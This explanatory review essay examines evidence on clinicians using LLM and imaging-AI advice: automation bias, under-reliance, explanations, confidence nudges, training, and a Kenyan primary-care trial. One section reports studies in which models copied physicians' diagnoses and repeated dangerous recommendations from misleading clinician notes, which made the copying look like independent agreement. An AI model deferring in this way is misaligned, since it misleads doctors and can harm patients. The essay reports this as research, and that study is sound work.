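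Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since the first trial to the workflow's design, because unaided physicians and the model alone both scored about the same as before. This is plausible, but the later trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot. Its participants were also more used to LLMs. About 31% used them less than once a month, compared with 58% in the earlier trial, so experience might explain part of the improvement.

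The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of physicians who then saw the AI's second opinion and answered each case again, so some of their 7-point gain may come simply from taking a second look. The comparison with the AI-first group doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned physicians to that group at random and those physicians answered each case only once.

The AI's advice also made some answers worse. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI's second opinion raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Most of the drops were one point out of four. On these parts, physicians who received the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who received it second.

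### When the doctor's opinion changes the model's

The second-opinion workflow did not reliably produce the independent analysis its designers intended. They had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers arrived in the same message. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not been given them. A physician reading the list would have taken the overlap for independent agreement, when the model had partly copied the physician's answers.

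Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested five models on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, and trainee physicians improved their diagnoses after seeing its list of possible diagnoses. The models also improved consistently when given lists pooled from several physicians, but a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

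Such a gain is hard to interpret, because a model given the right diagnosis can simply repeat it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this with 61 published case records and eight newer and older models, most of them in several settings. They gave each model the case alone, then with notes from a simulated clinician. The expert version included the correct diagnosis among several others. The misleading version left it out and recommended the tests and treatments that an inexperienced doctor might choose.

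The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert notes. Lopez and colleagues say that this gain reflects both better reasoning and copying, and that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average with the misleading notes, but the size of the drop varied greatly. GPT-4o, the model behind the two workflows that Everett and colleagues tested, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered at once and 1.7 to 4.4 points when it used reasoning, which means working through the problem in intermediate text before answering. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

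The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the recommendations that clinician raters judged could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average across models from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped in the three models tested this way.

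As a simpler safeguard, the software could generate the model's assessment from the case alone and save it before adding the doctor's opinion. The two opinions would then be independent, as pooling requires.

### Radiologists who undervalue the model

Radiologists tend to receive a number from the model, and using that number takes skill. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that gave professional radiologists different combinations of information. These could include an AI's estimate of how likely a condition such as pneumonia was, and contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

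They trace the failure to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating those predictions as independent of their own observations.

The second mistake is easier to see with numbers. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. That raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI's output is also six times as common in patients with pneumonia. If it were separate evidence, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the AI has responded to the same shadow, its output adds nothing. The probability is still 40%, and a radiologist who arrives at 80% has counted the shadow twice.

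Giving the AI too little weight does the most harm when it has detected something the radiologist missed. The two mistakes can partly offset each other when the AI and the radiologist have responded to the same feature, but a radiologist would have to know which situation applied to correct either mistake.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave participants a qualitative recommendation, which is less precise than a probability, and compared them with the radiologists. It found that both groups gave the AI too little weight.

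Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) kept the finding about these mistakes in a revision dated August 2026. This conclusion supports deferral, but the argument weakens if better training or displays can correct the errors. The AI in the experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, but the mistakes concern how people combine evidence, so better predictions alone would not eliminate them.

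### The pattern across hundreds of experiments

A few trials with a few dozen doctors each cannot show whether this is a general pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or online workers doing tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews.

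Hedges' g makes the results from these different tasks comparable. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so a g of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The second average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54) but still better than people working alone (g = 0.74).

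Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task. Participants spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

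*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint the same team released in October 2026, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than alone (0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. People compiled the earlier analysis by hand, and the agreement between the two makes the broad finding more credible than either analysis would alone.

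The experiments in both analyses may have given people little chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reports that most of the experiments in the 74 papers behind the first analysis left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. The combination of person and AI did somewhat better in experiments that gave this feedback. When participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but with explanations and no feedback it tended to fall short. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the results. But each session in the GPT-4 trials lasted an hour, which is little time to learn where a model goes wrong. A clinician who used the same system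 for a year and found out what happened to the patients might learn to use it better.

### What a written case leaves out

A vignette gives every participant the same facts, so researchers can score the answers against a standard. But it leaves out much of a clinician's work, because somebody has already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the first tests, and written up the results in a few paragraphs. In practice, the doctor has to decide what to ask, notice that the patient is short of breath, and discard most of the record. An LLM's answer is limited by the description it gets, and a doctor who has overlooked a symptom will not include it.

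The structured summary gives the model an advantage in comparisons with doctors, because it presents the case in the form that suits the model best. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs often learn from text that includes structured cases of this kind. GPT-4's score of 92% when working alone therefore does not measure how it would do with a patient who has just walked in, and Goh and colleagues warn against reading it as support for diagnosis without a physician. Comparing doctors with and without the model is fairer, since both groups read the same summary, but it also leaves out the doctor's work of collecting the facts.

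Working conditions also differ between the test and the ward. The participants had about ten minutes per case and no other patients waiting. A doctor on a busy ward might not consult the model, or might accept its answer without reading the reasons.

Participants could make mistakes without harming a patient or having to explain themselves to a family. The scoring in the GPT-4 trials also took no points off for wrong suggestions. In practice, each additional diagnosis on the list may lead to another scan or blood test, with its own risks and false alarms. A model that prompts doctors to consider more possibilities will therefore look better in a test that rewards coverage than in a clinic, where doctors have to follow up on those possibilities.

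For the first trial, four physicians picked six cases out of 105, leaving out simple ones and very rare ones. The trial therefore could not test whether a model helps doctors in a general clinic recognise the few patients with something serious among the many with something minor.

Finally, if a case was in a model's training text, the model may reproduce the diagnosis instead of working it out. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. The two diagnosis trials avoided this problem by using cases that nobody had released, and Lam and colleagues reduced it by choosing recent cases. The risk is greater in the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, which used published records. But their main comparison, between the same model with and without a clinician's notes, depends less on whether the cases were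 in the training text.

Experiments that plant errors in the model's advice can directly test how well clinicians notice them. Only trials with patients can show whether any of these gains also occur in a hospital.

### How old the models are

Medical research takes time to publish, and LLMs change quickly. The two trials published in 2024 and 2025 tested a model from 2023. In 2026, Everett and colleagues published a study of GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

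The delay most affects claims about how well the models perform alone. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (2025) combined 83 studies of generative AI and found an average diagnostic accuracy of 52.1%, about level with non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points below experts. The studies tested GPT-4 most often, so the average now describes what early chatbots could do. Most of the studies also had a high risk of bias.

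Later models do better on written cases. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an August 2026 *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues that collected such results. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE system chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time and primary care physicians 37%. Nearly all of this evidence has the limits of vignettes, and two of the four writers have commercial interests in medical care delivered by AI. Newer models have since replaced o3.

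These results are weak evidence of how well a clinician would do with a newer model. If clinicians follow even some of its advice, their scores should rise further above those of unaided colleagues, as they did in the pooled experiments where the AI was stronger. Clinicians using the model should find it harder to outscore the model alone, because it will be right in more of their disagreements. Newer models may also be more helpful in one respect, since the reasoning models that Lopez and colleagues tested were less easily misled by a mistaken doctor than GPT-4o was. But the doctors in that experiment were simulated, and a model that is harder to mislead may also be slower to accept a valid correction.

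## Why do clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

A clinician who uses a model's advice can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. An average score does not show whether a doctor lost marks by following the model or by ignoring it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, points out that leaving the decision to a person assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

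### How reducing one error can increase the other

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often the same physicians accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. They built CORA, an LLM system that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them beside its answer. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 219 of the 736 cases, either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

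| Who was right at first | Physician ended right | Physician ended wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| Only the physician | 31 | 17 | 48 |

The physicians accepted right advice 64% of the time and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. Although these rates are almost equal, the physicians missed 61 correct answers by rejecting right advice and lost 17 by accepting wrong advice, because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. If they had accepted CORA's answer in all 219 cases, they would have been right in 171 of them instead of 141.

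Suppose a hospital adds an on-screen warning to reduce automation bias, and physicians then accept all advice, right or wrong, 20 percentage points less often. They would keep about 10 more of their own right answers but reject about 34 more of CORA's, so the warning would reduce automation bias but make decisions worse. If CORA had been wrong in 171 of the disagreements and right in 48, instead of the reverse, the same warning would have improved decisions, because physicians would have kept about 34 more of their own right answers and rejected only about 10 more of CORA's.

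Making clinicians more sceptical of all of a model's advice helps only if the model is wrong in most of the cases where they disagree with it. Researchers create that situation when they plant many errors in the advice, so a remedy can do well in their experiment and still do harm with a model that is usually right. To help in both settings, a remedy has to make clinicians more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice.

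### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and were free to consult ordinary references and a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. Half received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

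Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed case.

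Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. A doctor who reads an incorrect lab report, or hears a wrong diagnosis from a trusted colleague, will also make more mistakes.

The trial's data cannot settle this objection, because every physician received advice and all of it came from an AI. Without a group that worked unaided, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from wrong advice lowering scores and how much from right advice raising them. Suppose physicians scored 85% on a case with right advice and 57% with wrong advice, and would have scored 75% with none. Then right advice would account for 10 of the 28 points and wrong advice for 18.

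A better design would give physicians identical recommendations, but tell some that an AI wrote them and others that a senior colleague did. A third group would get no advice. Some recommendations would be right and others wrong, and the software would record whether physicians looked anything up before answering. If physicians checked less and accepted more wrong recommendations when they thought an AI had written them, that would be evidence of a bias towards machines. If the supposed source made no difference, Zwaan and colleagues would be right.

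Doctors may accept wrong advice from AI because they trust machines too much, or because they trust any well-written opinion too much. A missed diagnosis harms the patient equally in both cases, but the remedies differ. A warning about AI makes sense if the problem is trust in machines. If the problem is trust in any well-written opinion, doctors need a quick way to check a claim, whatever its source.

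### Where the errors come from

One possible cause is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see or think of and adjust too little from it. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the order of events. Six breast radiologists at a single centre each read 200 mammography examinations. In 30% of the examinations, the researchers had moved the AI's recommendation by one category on a scale of how suspicious the images look, without telling the radiologists.

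AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's recommendation came first, radiologists followed an altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they read the examination first, they abandoned a correct reading for the altered recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Some of the errors in the AI-first readings may not have come from the AI, since radiologists reading unaided were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered examinations. But if anchoring on the AI's answer were the main cause, reading first should have protected them much better than it did.

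Clinicians' anchoring on their own answers is a more convincing explanation of under-reliance. In the four studies where Campagner and colleagues found no complementarity, clinicians answered first and then kept most of their wrong answers even when the AI's answer was right.

Checking also takes time and attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies of aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they are busy.

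AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study published in July 2026. The test set had 60 mammograms, 14 of them with false-negative AI suggestions, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, their eyes stopped on fewer places and for less time, so they missed cancers partly because they searched less. The AI's prompts also took time to deal with, as readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

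Lack of time cannot explain everything, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case. Fluent wording is another likely cause. People tend to hesitate or qualify what they say when they are unsure, and listeners use this to judge how far to trust them. But an LLM can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured how much a model's explanations change people's answers. They asked 257 medical students in China which of five drugs to prescribe in each of 15 cases. The students divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the model's reasoning. When the advice was right, students who saw the reasoning changed their answers as if the advice had an 88% chance of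 being right. When it was wrong, they changed them as if it had a 79% chance. They were somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong, but they gave even the wrong advice more credit than the model's overall accuracy of 73% justified.

Clinicians could correct such beliefs if they regularly found out who had been right, but often they do not find out because the patient goes home or sees another doctor. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested what happens when feedback is immediate. In two experiments, 223 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

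The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
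|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices may have made the labels look right. In the first experiment, they treated on average 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, of whom about 19 would recover. They treated only 17 of the others, of whom about 12 would recover. The recovery rate was 70% in both groups, but a physician who remembered the number of successes rather than the rate would conclude that the drug worked better in the first group. In the second experiment, physicians left only six or seven of the patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, so they had few cases from which they could learn that the drug was useless.

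In practice, doctors have much more information about their patients than a label. The researchers also did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, so participants may reasonably have assumed that it worked. They recruited participants online and relied on their word that they were doctors. Even so, outcome data alone did not correct the mistake, and in the first experiment neither participants' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how much they followed the labels.

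The result is also relevant to the objection by Zwaan and colleagues. In an earlier study with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern without describing the labels as AI-generated. This suggests people trust a classification because somebody has given it to them, though comparing two studies with different participants provides only weak evidence.

Some causes lie outside the clinician's reasoning. A doctor may follow the advice for fear of being blamed if they reject it and it turns out to be right, or because long use of the tool has weakened the skill needed to disagree with it.

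### Explanations

The usual proposal for preventing automation bias is to have the model explain its predictions, so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023), an early and influential test of this idea, showed clinicians written cases with predictions from an AI. Predictions from a standard model, with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the loss.

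The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations in that study highlighted that a biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians either did not notice this or did not know what to make of it.

Written explanations from an LLM have a further drawback, because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right 73% of the time, the average effect was a gain:

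0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

On these figures, explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. But students who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. For them, explanations would do more good than harm only if the AI were right more than about 78% of the time, and this AI was right less often than that. A hospital that wants its weaker clinicians to improve might reasonably choose differently from one that wants its experts to catch the model's errors.

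The format of an AI's explanation also affects how accurately clinicians diagnose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists, randomly assigned to four groups, diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, either a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

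Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short output. With the ranked list, they adopted a wrong first diagnosis 80.0% of the time, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks thorough.

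Part of the benefit may also have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and in 65% when it put a diagnosis at the top of a list. After a statistical adjustment for these differences, the results still favoured the reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant effect among cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

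The physicians in the study of CORA judged whether each passage it cited supported its answer. They were more likely to give up their own answer when they thought a passage did, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34.0% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

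There were few wrong answers, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers had good sources. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. The problem is probably that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

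AI systems that read medical images usually explain their results with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the scan that most influenced the result. The evidence for heatmaps is more favourable. In the mammography study, the six radiologists read the examinations again with heatmaps beside the AI's recommendations. They followed altered recommendations in 17.8% of readings when the AI came first, down from 36.1%, and in 17.2% when it came second, down from 33.9%. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0% in the AI-first readings. Accuracy on the unaltered examinations was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so the radiologists had not simply become more sceptical of all the AI's recommendations.

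A heatmap can help a radiologist check the AI's recommendation. If the AI rates a breast as suspicious but the heatmap highlights normal tissue, the radiologist can see the mismatch. But the experiment may have made this easier than it would be in practice. The researchers altered the recommendation, and if they kept the model's original heatmap, the two would have conflicted in a way that they would not when the model itself makes the mistake.

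The order of the readings also weakens the result. Each radiologist read the examinations unaided, then with the AI, then with the AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. By the last round they had seen every examination twice and had more experience of the AI, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Half of the examinations showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a commercial product would be. The study is therefore useful for showing that heatmaps can change behaviour, but not for estimating how often AI misleads radiologists in real screening.

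In another study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. It rose further to 88.5% with a heatmap, but this second increase was not statistically significant. The experiment did not focus on wrong advice, where a heatmap can help most.

### Displayed confidence and the nudge trial

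A model could also show a calibrated probability with its advice, which would help a doctor decide which advice to check, but showing probabilities can backfire when the advice comes with an explanation. Khanna and colleagues showed some students a single recommendation and others the top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. They suggest that the probabilities leave students unsure, and a persuasive explanation then convinces them to choose the wrong drug.

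They propose showing explanations only when the model is highly confident. They estimate that this would do better than always showing them, but they calculated this from the same experiment and have not tried the policy on anyone. The policy would also fail if the model were confident when wrong.

A rating from outside the model partly avoids that weakness. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. The physicians had received AI training, at least 10 hours of it according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. They worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

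Half of the physicians also received a two-part nudge. They first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, which was meant to set realistic expectations. They then saw a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour, which averaged the assessments of three LLMs from different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

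This is the best evidence so far that a small change to the display can limit the damage from planted errors. But an average over all six cases cannot show whether physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong or just more suspicious. Because half of the recommendations were wrong, general suspicion would probably raise the score too. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the gain could come from either.

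Planted errors are also easier for other models to catch than natural ones. Because a researcher wrote the error, there was no particular reason for the three LLMs that rated the advice to make it too. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, as Zöller and colleagues found when they compared LLMs with physicians. The light beside a wrong diagnosis would then be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on the colours might be less likely to question the diagnosis than one with no light. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the trial with errors that models make unprompted, at their usual rate.

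### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is for clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the model's. Pesapane and colleagues recommend this for mammography, where the radiologist would read the images unaided and document that first impression. The written answer makes any disagreement visible, so the doctor has to choose between two opinions instead of defaulting to the model's.

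The experiments suggest that having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice helps less than its advocates hope. In the mammography study, radiologists followed the altered recommendations almost as often when they read the mammograms first as when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

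Deciding first can also increase under-reliance, since people may defend an answer they have already given. The same physicians rejected CORA's right answer in 61 of 171 cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who received the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who received it second. That system was more accurate than the physicians and had no planted errors, so the physicians gained by following it. With a less reliable system, deciding first might work better because it protects the physician's own opinion.

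If clinicians must give their own answer before seeing the model's, they spend the full time on every patient, and a hospital that bought the software to save work loses much of the saving. The hospital could instead ask for a first answer only when a mistake would be serious or the model is known to perform poorly.

### Training

Many guidelines recommend training clinicians to question AI. In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of this training was not enough to prevent harm from planted errors. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced that harm, because every participant had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 physicians in its randomised trial of LLM access had received AI training. Measuring the effect of training would require comparing trained doctors with untrained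 ones.

Clinical experience partly protects against following wrong advice. In the mammography study, the least experienced radiologists followed altered recommendations in 41.7% of AI-first readings without heatmaps, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists. An earlier study described by the Radiological Society of North America found that wrong AI advice could seriously impair mammogram readers at every level of expertise.

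General warnings that LLMs make mistakes may not help much, since a doctor can believe the warning and still not know which recommendation is wrong. Pesapane and colleagues suggest teaching the common ways a system fails and reviewing cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Medical schools have begun to try similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a chatbot built for the exercise.

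Going over disagreements also gives clinicians feedback that their work often lacks. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians had feedback after every patient and did not learn from it. However, they saw only whether the patient recovered, which depended partly on chance and on their own choice to treat. A teacher can tell a radiologist that a biopsy found cancer in the area the AI left unmarked, or that the AI was right about a shadow the radiologist dismissed. The course should include both kinds of case, because a doctor who practises only on the model's failures will learn to reject its advice when it is right.

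## What happens when these systems are used in patient care?

Very few medical AI systems have been tested to see whether patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) looked for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by 5 December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and found only three evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed some studies, though even ten times as many evaluated devices would be only about 30. It also did not cover software that needs no clearance.

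### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first randomised trials of whether advice from an LLM improves patients' health. The trial took place in and around Nairobi, at 16 primary care clinics in a private network called Penda Health. Patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Both groups used the same electronic record.

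*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o during the consultation. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still reject the advice.

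NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the boy home.

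The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which of them had seen a clinician with AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two independent family physicians judged each possible failure.

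| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not establish that the tool helped patients, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. The AI Consult group had eight more failures before adjustment, and the 23% decrease that NPR reported is the adjusted figure.

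### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why adjustment reversed the direction of the result, but their breakdown of patients by clinic suggests a reason. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, and the clinicians with the tool saw a larger share of their patients in those clinics, the tool will look worse than it is. This invented example has 1,000 patients in each group.

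| | Failures with tool | Failures without tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 800 (4%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

Patients do better with the tool in both clinics but worse overall, because most patients treated with the tool attend the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

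The imbalance in Kenya was smaller than in this example but still substantial. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the others. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. Individual clinicians can also distort the raw totals. A busy clinical officer whose patients often come back adds many failures to one group's total, while the adjusted analysis treats them as the results of one clinician with a high failure rate.

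The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is less certain than it may appear. The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, partly because the researchers used a statistical model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. They used it because each clinic had only about 12 failures. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other group, and left them out of the analysis. The difference of 32 patients is small in a trial of this size, but it is four times the difference in failures.

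The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers chose a sample size that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Outside academics later calculated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

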